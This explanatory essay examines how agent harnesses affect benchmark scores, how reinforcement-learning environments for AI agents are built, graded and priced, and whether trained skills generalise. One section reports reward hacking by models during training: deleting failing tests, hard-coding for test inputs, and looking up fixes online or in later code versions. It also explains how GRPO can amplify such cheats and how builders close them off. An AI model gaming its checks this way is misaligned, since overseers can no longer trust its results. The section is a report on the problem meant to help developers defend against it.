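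The differences grow on harder tasks. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, which allows up to eight hours per task, the better model depended on the harness. Claude Opus 5 solved 36 tasks in the OpenHands harness and 19 in the Pi harness, while GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in Pi.

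Li and colleagues didn't repeat their runs, so a difference of two or three tasks in their data means little, but a drop from 36 to 19 is hard to attribute to chance. If a rerun changed about 13% of outcomes, as on Liu and Han's hard tasks, about eight of the 63 tasks would change, and the gains and losses would mostly cancel out.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the same test

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests agents on small, unfamiliar games whose rules they have to work out by playing. In September 2026 the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, at a cost of $19,000.

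The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep, so Astra has to continue from those notes at each step. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and compacts the conversation when it gets long.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Where both harnesses solved a game at the same reasoning setting, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

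This is the closest thing to an overnight release in the evidence on harnesses. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier case of the same change, for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. In one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with both settings on.

The gain came from keeping work the model had already done, though, rather than from a better plan or division of labour. Developers using OpenAI's interface could already switch these settings on, so the benchmark had been understating an ability that some users probably had. The gain is still an unwelcome surprise for a forecaster who extrapolates benchmark scores.

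### A better model in the same harness

The 99.9% score circulated alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which, TNW notes, came from the Standard harness. With both models in the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, a larger gain than Astra got from changing harness. Even if Sol's score tripled with the better settings, it would reach about 23%.

The studies that let us compare the two kinds of change mostly look like this:

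| Benchmark | Model fixed, harness changed (points) | Harness fixed, model changed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, in Zhang and colleagues | 9.5 (Opus 4.5, two harnesses) | 4.9 (six leading models) |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, in Dan and colleagues | 0.9 to 7.5 (three models) | 10.3 (five models in mini-SWE-agent) |
| Agents' Last Exam, in Liu and Han | 4.9 (five harnesses) | 16.8 (twelve models) |
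| Terminal-Bench 4, in Li and colleagues | 6 to 27 (five models) | 43 to 54 (five models, four harnesses) |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness as baseline | 37 (GPT-6 Astra) | 55 (GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra) |

The right-hand column depends heavily on which models the researchers picked. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved under 10% of the Terminal-Bench tasks in every harness, and leaving it out would shrink the range in that column. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models of similar strength. Their support comes from the first row, where the models are close together.

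A single model upgrade can improve results less than the table suggests. On Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks, Claude Opus 5 passed 35 or 36 in Claude Code, and its successor, Opus 5.5, passed 36 or 37. When DeepSeek replaced V4-Flash with V4.1-Flash, the number of passes rose from 19 to 27 in OpenCode but fell from 22 to 20 or 21 in mini-SWE-agent, so testing the upgrade in only one of these harnesses would have been misleading.

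Over a longer period, better models make much more difference than the choice of harness. In mini-SWE-agent, which does very little for the model, the number of passes ranges from 13 or 15 for the weakest Qwen model to 37 for Opus 5.5. Switching between the three harnesses never changes the number by nearly as much.

### Why the results conflict

Many of the big harness effects come from something breaking. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. In their own data, OpenCode trailed the other harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, probably because of a cap on response length. When the model hit the cap, Claude Code prompted it to continue and OpenCode didn't, and 33 of the 34 runs that ended this way failed. Raising the cap seemed to help, though that result fell just short of statistical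 significance.

Li and colleagues found similar problems by reading the logs. Pi's command line has no default time limit, so 34 runs hung on a final command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra mostly avoided this by setting its own time limits. OpenHands stops a run after several identical failed actions. It stopped 55 runs, only one of which scored anything, and 48 of them were stopped because Kimi K3 kept sending an edit request with the contents missing. Kimi did best in openJiuwen, which resumed responses that had been cut short and tended to suit models that make this sort of error.

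The fit between a model and a harness can also come from training. Liu and Han relay a finding that models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while base models varied much less. This would explain the CORE-Bench jump quite well, but it can't be the full explanation, because a developer's own harness is not always the best one for its models. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code was the best harness for Claude on two of three benchmarks, and that Codex was never the best for GPT-6 Astra.

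How much a harness adds also depends on the task. An agent fixing a bug with a test suite gets regular feedback in any harness. In an unfamiliar game, the agent has to remember what it learned twenty moves ago, and a harness that drops that information seriously hurts its performance. Even within one benchmark of professional work, Kimi scored 25 points higher in openJiuwen than in Pi on life-science tasks, but slightly lower on computing and maths.

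Token budgets explain less than people often assume. When METR quadrupled the tokens as a check, the results barely changed. Tight limits can matter more, though. Liu and Han mention a context-management package that nearly doubled a small model's score when the model could take in only 20,000 tokens.

After registering his predictions, Starace tested five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The harnesses were a ReAct loop, a planner that hands its plan to an executor, and a trio of planner, actor and rater. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 28 points. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points.

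Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the harness turned out to be wrong. But he ran every model with its reasoning mode switched off, to save money, and the ReAct loop had a different set of tools. A separate planning stage probably helps most when the model can't think before it acts. Consistent with this, Liu and Han found that a Qwen model with thinking switched off lost 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but none in Claude Code or OpenCode. Part of what an elaborate harness adds may be planning that current models already do themselves when reasoning is switched on.

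### What an outer loop can compute that a single answer can't

A harness can also help for a mathematical reason. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) asked why very simple procedures run outside a model improve strong models, and whether a model could learn to run the procedure internally.

Their example is path-finding on a map of N towns joined by one-way roads, where the task is to decide whether you can drive from town s to town t. The model only answers whether there is a road from town u to town v, which is a table lookup. The harness keeps a list of towns reached so far, queries the model about the roads out of each one, adds any new towns, and stops when it reaches t or has no towns left to check. It needs at most N² queries and about one bit of memory per town.

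A network that gets the whole table and must answer in one pass has a fixed number of layers, however big the map is. One natural method is to join short routes into longer ones. The first round finds all routes of up to two roads, the second up to four, and the third up to eight, so a route of 1,000 roads takes ten rounds. The layers can only do a limited number of rounds, so some maps have routes too long for the network to find this way.

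Gai and colleagues prove that no other method avoids this limit, assuming NL ⊄ TC⁰, a conjecture that most complexity theorists believe. The conjecture is roughly that circuits of fixed depth can't solve every problem of this path-finding kind. Letting the network write a few intermediate steps doesn't help if the number of steps grows only logarithmically with input size. So a model can perform every step of a strategy correctly and still be unable to carry out the strategy within a single short answer.

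One study trained a "student" model on transcripts of a "teacher", a model of the same size working inside a harness. On bracket-matching and a box-pushing puzzle, the student stayed below the teacher regardless of changes to the training data, but larger students caught up. On competition mathematics, a small Qwen model solved about 31% of problems by itself and 43.6% with a harness that made 85 calls, sampling many solutions and then merging them in stages. A student with 1.7 billion parameters levelled off near 36%, while one with 4 billion closed the gap.

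Writing out more steps also closed the gap. On long arithmetic expressions, a model trained to write 19 of the 20 steps did as well as one that used a harness to search and backtrack.

This limits what the theorem implies about agents. A model in a plain loop can write its list of towns to a file and go on for hundreds of steps, so it isn't restricted to a short answer. The proof gives good reason to expect a large gain from putting a model in any loop, but much less reason to expect an elaborate loop to beat a simple one once the model can reason at length and take notes. Gai and colleagues' experiment with a stronger mathematics model also suggests this, since harnesses making up to seven calls did not clearly improve the model's results.

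### How far cheap assembly gets you

In 2026, assembling an agent for programming tasks takes little work. A loop with one tool does about as well on average as a commercial product built by a large team. Years of work on the product haven't clearly raised its scores either. Liu and Han cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one harness that found no significant gain with the model held fixed, while token use nearly doubled. They also found that Opus 5 scored within one task of its usual result when run in a year-old release of Claude Code.

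The openJiuwen framework came without a coding agent, so Li and colleagues assembled one from its public parts: seven tools, a task loop, compaction and some safety checks. It scored highest with four of the five models on one of their benchmarks, though they had the framework to build on. For comparison, Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models in its original time-horizon paper.

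The engineering in commercial harnesses may instead improve convenience and reduce cost. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in Pi and $19.94 in DeepSeek's harness, and it scored higher in Pi.

None of this is good evidence that models have a lot of hidden ability that a clever loop could release. Changing a working harness moves scores by only a few points, except on ARC-AGI-3, CORE-Bench and a few badly matched pairs of model and harness. In most of those exceptions, the original harness was limiting the model. Forecasters should expect scores to jump when someone finds and fixes such a fault. The jump can be large, as with Astra, but the gains stop once the fault is gone.

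The loop can also be as short as a hundred lines of code because the model has already learned in training how to use it. Li and colleagues examined 192 points at which an agent received an error it could act on, mostly in OpenHands and Pi. In 180 of them, the model started responding without prompting from the harness. The base models in the previous section were weak at this.

Even for today's models, the evidence is limited to tasks that last hours and whose results a program can check. A plain loop discards its history when a task ends, and none of these benchmarks tests whether an agent remembers what its user told it days earlier. Karpathy gave the lack of such memory as one of his reasons for not hiring an agent.

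## What it takes to train a model to act

Agents running in a plain loop respond to errors because developers have trained them to, mostly with reinforcement learning (RL) on simulated work. The method takes a few lines to describe, but it needs tens of thousands of tasks that a program can check. Much of the deliberate effort in building agents now goes into supplying these tasks.

### One round of reinforcement learning

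Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at repairs like the login bug. The environment, a copy of the code repository, runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer where the model can run commands without damaging anything. A round of training goes like this:

1. The training program starts 64 copies of the environment, and the model attempts the task in each. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
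2. The grader gives each attempt a reward, 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.
3. The program calculates how much better or worse each attempt did than the group as a whole.
4. It adjusts the model's weights so that the text the model wrote in the better attempts becomes more likely, and the text in the worse attempts less likely.
5. It moves on to the next task with the slightly changed model.

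Many developers calculate the relative score with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a variant of it. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, write it like this:

score_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / (σ(R) + δ)

R_i is the reward for attempt i, mean(R) and σ(R) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two of ten attempts pass, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each success scores 2 and each failure −0.5. If one of 64 passes, that success scores about 7.9 and each failure about −0.13, so training reinforces a rare success very strongly.

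If all 64 fail or all 64 pass, every reward equals the mean, so every score is zero and the weights don't change. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, uses the reward minus the mean without the division, but identical rewards still give scores of zero.

GRPO applies an attempt's score to everything the model wrote in it. If the agent opened three irrelevant files before fixing the login function, training reinforces opening those files too. Pointless steps are about as common in failed attempts, so their effects should roughly cancel out over many groups, but this takes a lot of attempts.

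### Getting the difficulty right

If a model passes a task with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 64 attempts and a 2% pass rate, that's about 73%. With a 0.2% pass rate, it's about 12%, so the model learns nothing from about seven in eight groups of 64 attempts, and the computing spent on them is wasted. OpenAI's Universe agents, which started out acting at random, had an extreme form of this problem.

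In January 2026, Barber and Denain published, in a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, interviews with 18 people at AI labs and at companies that build environments. Several interviewees wanted the model to pass a training task at least 2–3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. One reason was that a task the model never passes may be broken, and the only way to find out is to have another person try to solve it without seeing the answer. Interviewees also wanted tasks of varying difficulty, because tasks the model always fails can become learnable after it has trained on easier ones. Once the model passes a task about 70% of the time, a developer might drop it.

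The published training runs use similar rules to filter tasks by difficulty. DeepSeek kept only the synthetic tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. *SWE-Universe* (2026), which describes a large collection of programming environments, reports removing tasks that were too easy or too hard before RL. Golubev and colleagues dropped tasks that the model had never solved or had solved two-thirds of the time.

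Small design choices can undermine this. Golubev and colleagues reduced the reward when an attempt took too many steps. Under their formula, a group of 64 failures no longer all score zero, because short failures score higher than long ones. The model would then learn to give up sooner, which is another good reason to discard hopeless tasks.

### What twelve people gained from public data

Golubev and colleagues, most of them at Nebius AI, show what a small team can achieve with this procedure. They started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model whose weights anyone can download. It solved only 11% of SWE-bench Verified, mostly because it wrote badly formatted commands.

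They first trained the model to avoid formatting errors by having it imitate its own successful attempts. They ran it ten times on each of 7,249 training tasks, kept the 6,548 attempts that passed (about 9%), and fine-tuned the model on them, leaving out any step that had triggered a formatting error. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in two stages, with ten attempts per task. In the second stage, they doubled both the number of steps allowed and the amount of text the model could take in.

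| After each stage, in % | SWE-bench Verified, one attempt | SWE-bench Verified, at least one success in ten | New bug reports from June 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.4 | 31.0 | 14.6 |
| Imitating its own successes | 20.5 | 43.0 | 21.0 |
| RL, stage one | 35.7 | 54.6 | 31.2 |
| RL, stage two | 39.0 | 58.4 | 31.7 |

The first stage of RL helped most. The second stage made no clear difference on the new bug reports, and some of its gain on SWE-bench Verified may come from the test setup, because Golubev and colleagues gave the earlier versions half as much context. *SWE-Universe* reports a smaller gain from RL, which raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from about 32% to a peak of 42% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark that covers several programming languages.

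The training data also took little human labor to produce. Golubev and colleagues used SWE-rebench, a public dataset that its developers built automatically from about 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) on GitHub. The developers kept the changes that came with tests, had a language model write installation instructions for each project, and checked that the tests failed before the change and passed after it. Golubev and colleagues then removed two-thirds of the resulting 21,336 tasks, including those with unclear descriptions, those that required the model to guess a name the tests relied on, and those whose tests gave inconsistent results over 50 runs. This left 1.6% of the original pull requests, but nobody had to write new tests because programmers had already written them for their own purposes.

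### The work of building environments

Few other occupations have produced millions of tasks that come with automatic checks. Barber and Denain found significant growth in what they call enterprise workflows, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records in Salesforce. Someone has to build the environment, the tasks and the checks for these workflows.

Agents usually train in a copy of real software. In a copy of Airbnb, for example, the task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city for certain dates. The agent receives a structured description of the page and responds with clicks and typed text, and a grader checks its final answer. The training only works if the filters, dates and prices behave as they do on the real site. One researcher complained that many suppliers use AI to quickly write buggy websites, and that these are useless for training.

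The next job is writing tasks. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), by Kourabi and Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, AI labs hire finance professionals, doctors and lawyers through contracting firms, usually for at least three months. These experts design tasks, write model solutions, and either specify an automatic check or write a rubric, a list of criteria for grading. Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that knowledge of the field and skill at prompting mattered more for this work than knowledge of machine learning.

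Interviewees generally said managing these people was harder than finding them. Someone has to check each task, keep contractors motivated, and make sure they aren't using a language model to do the work. One founder of an environment company said the only limit on its revenue was the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality.

Grading gets harder as tasks become more realistic. Many fixes may pass the same tests, though an experienced engineer would prefer some to others. Companies that build training environments are also combining products, so that an agent might work in a code editor and a browser while a simulated colleague asks for a change over Slack. The grader then has to judge the result of a long task whose requirements changed halfway through.

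Many small firms do this work. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments, most with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. They believe Anthropic alone was buying from more than a dozen.

### Closing off the shortcuts

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality. Reward hacking means getting a high score from the grader without doing the task as intended. An agent fixing the login bug could delete the failing test, or add a line that handles only the exact input the test uses. One researcher described models finding the solution by searching online, or by opening later versions of the project that already contained the fix. Liu and Han saw the same behavior when they gave agents web access.

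The GRPO formula shows why this is so troublesome. A hacked success earns the same reward of 1 as an honest one. If only one of 64 attempts passes, and it does so by cheating, it scores 7.9 and the update pushes the model strongly towards cheating. A loophole the model found once can become its usual behavior after more rounds. Hard tasks are the most vulnerable because they produce few honest successes to compete with the hack.

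Each loophole needs its own fix. The builder can delete the project's later history from the sandbox, cut off internet access, and have the grader restore the original test files before running them. To prevent one shortcut in its synthetic tasks, DeepSeek required each task's reference solution to use only the provided tools and not read the underlying database directly. One founder told Barber and Denain that checking for reward hacking takes "many many iterations".

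These repairs seem to have partly worked. Interviewees said that models reward hacked less than they had a year earlier, though reward hacking remained a top concern. *Scaling Environments and Verifiers for Software Engineering Agents*, a UC Berkeley thesis, found that good environments and graders were not enough on the hardest coding tasks, where models still reward hacked, avoided low-level code, and wrote fast routines that worked only for particular inputs.

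### What it costs

As of January 2026, the prices that Barber and Denain and Kourabi and Patel reported were:

| Purchase | Price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000; $20,000 is rare | Barber and Denain |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | up to about $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Supply contract | often more than $1 million a quarter; one researcher had seen $300,000 to $500,000 | Barber and Denain |
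| Exclusive rights | four to five times the normal price | Barber and Denain |

Copies of software are expensive, but many tasks can share one. If 300 tasks share a $300,000 copy of Slack, the copy adds $1,000 to the cost of each. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites. At $20,000 each, those would cost only a few million dollars.

The largest figure, which Barber and Denain cite, comes from the technology news site The Information. It reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At $1,000 per task, $1 billion would buy a million tasks. Anthropic may not end up spending that much, and the sum is still small next to the cost of computing. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected computing budget for research and development in 2026 at about $19 billion.

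Some of that computing goes into attempting the tasks. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (August 2025) estimated its cost in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They expected an average attempt to reach 500,000 tokens within a year, up from about 100,000 at the time. They priced the tokens at $15 per million, which is what xAI charged customers for Grok 4's output, because computing used for training can't also serve customers. At that price, one attempt costs $7.50 and 64 attempts cost $480. They assumed a lab would use each task in five training runs, which brings the total to $2,400 per task.

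From this they argued that labs shouldn't try to save money on tasks. If a lab spends $2,400 on computing for a task, buying a poor one for $100 wastes most of the money. They predicted that labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task and lose interest in tasks that software generates in bulk.

Erdil and colleagues write for Mechanize, a company that builds and sells RL environments, so they stand to gain if labs take this advice. The estimate is also rough, because it uses a retail price, which includes profit, and because part of a transcript is text returned by tools, which usually costs less to process than text the model generates. Using groups of ten attempts, as Golubev and colleagues did, lowers the cost per run from $480 to $75.

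The case for quality doesn't depend on the exact price of a task, though. At $480 per group, a task with a 2% pass rate costs about $660 in computing for each group that contains a success, and one with a 0.2% pass rate costs about $4,000. Poor calibration can waste more money than a good task costs. The prediction about prices looks early rather than wrong. Five months later, most of the prices Barber and Denain heard were still below $2,000.

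### What an open-weight pipeline contains

DeepSeek has described its agent training in more detail than American labs usually do. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists 85,267 agent tasks of four types:

- 50,275 search tasks, in which the agent answers questions using real web search
- 24,667 programming tasks from GitHub
- 5,908 problems in mathematics, logic and data science that the agent solves by running code
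- 4,417 general tasks in 1,827 synthetic environments

At the market prices above, that many tasks would cost between $17 million and $170 million. DeepSeek avoided most of this cost by having its own models do much of the building. For the search tasks, one agent researched an obscure subject and wrote a question about it, several others tried to answer it, and another checked the results. The pipeline kept a question only if the reference answer was right and all the attempted answers were wrong.

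The general tasks started with a category such as travel planning. An agent collected data for a small database, wrote tools for using it, and then wrote a simple task, a program to solve it, and a program to check the solution. It then made the task harder step by step, updating both programs. One task asked for a three-day trip that never repeats a hotel or restaurant, with a meal budget that depends on the price of the hotel. Such a plan is hard to find but easy to check. On a sample of 50 general tasks, DeepSeek's previous model solved 12% on its first attempt, and the best commercial model solved 62%.

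This is evidence that generated tasks can be good enough to be worth the computing. In a separate experiment, RL on the general tasks alone raised scores on three tool-use benchmarks that DeepSeek hadn't trained on, while RL on search and code alone did not. But people still had to design the generators, which work best when a program can check the answer.

DeepSeek's next report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes how the company trained a separate specialist model for each area, such as mathematics, coding and agent work, first by fine-tuning on good examples and then with GRPO. More than ten of these specialists served as teachers for one final model. The final model generated its own attempts, and training moved its word-by-word probabilities towards those of the teacher for that kind of task.

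This replaced an earlier stage in which DeepSeek trained one model on all kinds of tasks together. According to the report, mixed RL tends to make the combined model worse than the specialists. For tasks without a clear right answer, DeepSeek had the model itself grade the attempts using rubrics, and also trained it with RL to grade better.

Much of the work doesn't show in the finished model. DeepSeek built a platform that runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at a time on one cluster, ranging from single function calls to complete virtual machines. The paper describing the platform, *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), has more than 80 authors.

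Some of the problems are subtle. When a machine fails or a more urgent job takes it over, simply restarting the interrupted attempts from the beginning would gradually train the model to give shorter answers, because short attempts are more likely to finish before an interruption. DeepSeek instead saves every token as the model produces it and continues from the saved text.

Another problem arises because the model activates only some of its parts for each token. The software that generates the attempts and the software that updates the weights can activate different parts for the same text, so an update may change parts that didn't produce the attempt. DeepSeek now records which parts were active during generation and activates the same ones during the update. *DeepSeek-V3.2* calls this crucial for stable training.

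Once one team has solved such problems, other teams can copy the solutions. Moonshot AI published some of its tools for running agents at scale along with the weights of its Kimi K3 model, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

DeepSeek's final models score well on SWE-bench Verified, the standard coding test. V3.2 solved 73.1% of the problems, and V4-Pro solved 80.6% about six months later, using only a command line and a file-editing tool. RL alone didn't produce that gain, because V4-Pro is also more than twice the size of V3.2 and had new pretraining. Golubev and colleagues' comparison is better evidence of what agent training adds, because it started with a single model and trained it in stages.

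### How much of the ability comes from this stage

Barak's 2023 estimate that pretraining accounts for 99.9% of the computing in an agent is no longer close to true for at least one strong model. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning budget for V3.2 exceeded 10% of its pretraining cost, and performance kept improving as the company raised the budget. Kourabi and Patel put the share at about 5% for Qwen and probably lower for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

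The analysts also claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so that 18 months of progress came from post-training alone. OpenAI has not disclosed this. If it's true, RL may have added new abilities, or it may have released abilities that GPT-4o already had. In the second case, GPT-4o had a large overhang, but it took 18 months of work and a great deal of computing to use it up.

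Some of the agent records that developers now train base models on also come from RL. Kourabi and Patel say that labs reuse records from earlier RL runs in mid-training, a further round of text prediction before post-training. In 2026, Qin and colleagues' Qwen base model, given some opening steps and hints, fixed about as many bugs as Golubev and colleagues' larger Qwen model managed in 2025 only after RL. The reuse of RL records probably helps explain this.

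### Behaviour that nobody specified

People choose the tasks, graders, penalties and sandboxes, but a grader usually scores only the result. Golubev and colleagues rewarded passing the tests and penalised very long attempts. They gave no direct reward for reading an error message carefully or for backtracking (abandoning an approach that isn't working and trying another). If attempts that backtrack pass more often than attempts that stick with a bad fix, training still makes backtracking more common.

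Karpathy described this kind of result in a review of 2025 that Barber and Denain quote. He wrote that language models trained on many checkable tasks "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans".

The word "spontaneously" is fair if it means that nobody wrote the strategies down, but RL can only reinforce what the model already does at least occasionally. Pretraining data contains many examples of people changing their minds, and Qin and colleagues' base models already recovered from some failed tests. The post-trained versions did so about twice as often. When developers want a behavior that a model almost never shows, they first have to prompt the model to do it. For V3.2, DeepSeek had examples of reasoning and examples of tool use, but none that combined them. It instructed the model to use tools while reasoning, got a few usable attempts, and used RL to reinforce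 them.

Some behaviour falls in between. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot AI's report on an earlier model, describes an agent that splits a job among sub-agents working in parallel. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives the reward for the agent in charge:

reward = r_perf + λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish

The first term rewards success at the task. The second rewards time saved compared with doing the work in sequence, and the third rewards having every sub-agent finish. During training, Moonshot AI gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero. The extra rewards got the model to try working in parallel, and removing them stopped it from earning points for starting needless sub-agents. So engineers specified that the model should try parallel work, but the model learned when to use it from training on results. According to the survey,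 Moonshot AI hasn't published enough detail for anyone to reproduce this.

Behaviour that nobody specified can also hurt performance. DeepSeek found that V3.2 often checked its own work repeatedly, sometimes until it ran out of context, which lowered its scores. This habit may have arisen in the same way as useful backtracking, since checking an answer often helps and rewarding correct results doesn't teach a model when to stop.

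Engineers tend to start controlling such behaviour deliberately once they notice it. DeepSeek trained separate V4 specialists for different levels of effort, each with its own length penalty. For the highest level, it also adds an instruction to write out the alternatives considered and the hypotheses rejected. On Terminal-Bench 2, V4-Pro scored 59.1% with reasoning switched off and 67.9% at the highest level.

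## Whether trained skill spreads to work no one built an environment for

In most of these training runs, developers tested the model on the kind of work it had practised. Golubev and colleagues trained on bug reports from GitHub and tested on others from the same site. Their results don't show whether the same practice would help a model file an expense report, and much of the dispute about agents depends on whether skill spreads that way. If it spreads widely, a finite set of environments is enough, and agents can eventually do work that nobody prepared them for. If it doesn't, developers must build environments and graders for each kind of work, and capable agents will arrive one occupation at a time.

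A model that has practised fixing a login bug might get better at login bugs in other programs, then at other bugs, then at finding out why a company's accounts don't balance, which takes some of the same habits. It is less clear why it would get better at calming an angry customer. Researchers call improvement on closely related tasks near transfer and improvement on distant ones far transfer. Hardly anyone doubts near transfer, but people disagree about how far the gains extend and whether more varied training extends them further.

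### The case that variety produces general skill

The founders of Mechanize, which sells RL environments, have made the most explicit case that trained skill can spread. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare today's RL with language modelling before GPT-3, when researchers pretrained a model on general text and then fine-tuned it separately for each task. GPT-3 often made fine-tuning unnecessary, because a model trained on enough varied text could pick up a new task from a few examples. The founders think RL is still at the earlier stage, where labs train on a few environments and get skills that fail outside them. They expect training across thousands of diverse environments to produce agents that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

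They also estimate how much practice material this would take, measured by how long a person would need to do all the tasks once. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, that is about six years of continuous work. Its RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and a stage as large as frontier pretraining would use about a thousand times as many:

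6 years × (6 × 10²⁶ ÷ 6 × 10²³) = 6,000 years

This assumes that developers make as many attempts per task as DeepSeek did. With more attempts per task, the same computing would cover fewer tasks. Barnett and colleagues conclude that the figure is probably on the order of 10,000 years, comparable to the human effort behind Windows Server 2008 or the game GTA V.

A large lab could probably afford that. Six thousand years is about 6.6 million eight-hour tasks, which would cost about $7 billion at $1,000 each. But the calculation only estimates how many tasks it would take to use up a pretraining-sized budget. The claim that skill becomes general at that point rests entirely on the analogy with GPT-3.

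Barnett and colleagues propose taking the tasks from existing software, a method they call replication training. The model receives a detailed specification of a program and has to write a new program that behaves identically. If the original is a command-line tool that encrypts files, the grader can run both programs on the same files and compare the results. The internet has a great deal of software to copy, and a long copying task rewards reading instructions closely, noticing earlier mistakes and carrying on after setbacks. Base models lacked these habits in Qin and colleagues' tests, so it would matter a lot if a model could learn them by copying software and use them in other work.

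The proposal's supporters admit several weaknesses. Writing thorough tests still takes substantial engineering, and programmers rarely have to copy a program exactly. Barnett and colleagues doubt that replication training would lead to full automation of labour, because a model that codes well from a precise specification may still be poor at management or at planning outside software.

An earlier essay, *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), described what environments of the time left out. Most didn't let an agent work with more than two others, and the standard connection to Slack couldn't search messages. Graders also had trouble judging whether code would be easy to maintain, or whether an agent had understood a customer who didn't quite know what they wanted. Replication training, in which agents copy existing software, avoids that last problem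 because it starts with a complete specification, so it could supply a lot of practice without ever training agents to work out what someone wants.

The essay attributes the narrowness of current agents to a lack of data rather than to the learning method. Nobody could have trained GPT-4 on the text available in 1980, however much computing power they had, and Erdil and colleagues think RL in 2025 was in a similar position. This is plausible but hard to refute, because supporters can always blame a failure to generalise on having too few environments.

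### The case that developers must build in each skill

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who founded DeepLearning.AI, describes current training as piecemeal. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, he writes that pretraining on the public web gave models their wide knowledge, and that progress became harder once labs had used up most of that text. To improve a model in a niche of healthcare or finance, researchers find or generate data for that niche, remove poor text and duplicates, and paraphrase the rest. To train it to use a web browser, they build many simulated environments for a narrow set of tasks.

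Ng contrasts this with people, who generalise far more from far less practice. He still expects piecemeal work and the limited generalisation that models do show to keep improving them rapidly, though he sees many years of hard work ahead.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used a similar observation to argue about timelines in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Labs were paying a supply chain of companies to teach models to use browsers and build financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this "pre-baking" is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that if they won't, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not close. He defines AGI as the ability to automate about 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

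Patel considers two replies. The first is that labs only need to train an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how to make models learn. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve that problem, and notes that an AI researcher doesn't need to know how to make PowerPoint slides. The second is that training a skill once and sharing it among all copies of a model is more efficient. He accepts this for browsers and terminals, but thinks most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company.

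Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said that part of the job was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that a lab could easily train a model for it. Patel argues that nobody would pay for a training run to suit the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the next small task, and that employers value people because they don't need custom training for each one.

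The macrophage example seems stronger to me than the dilemma. A company can sell spreadsheet skills this year, so buying environments makes sense even for a lab that expects a much better learner in three years. The spending shows that labs don't expect such a learner immediately, but it is weak evidence about whether they expect one by 2029. The macrophage example doesn't depend on what labs believe, because every job includes some work like it that is too small and too local for anyone to build an environment for.

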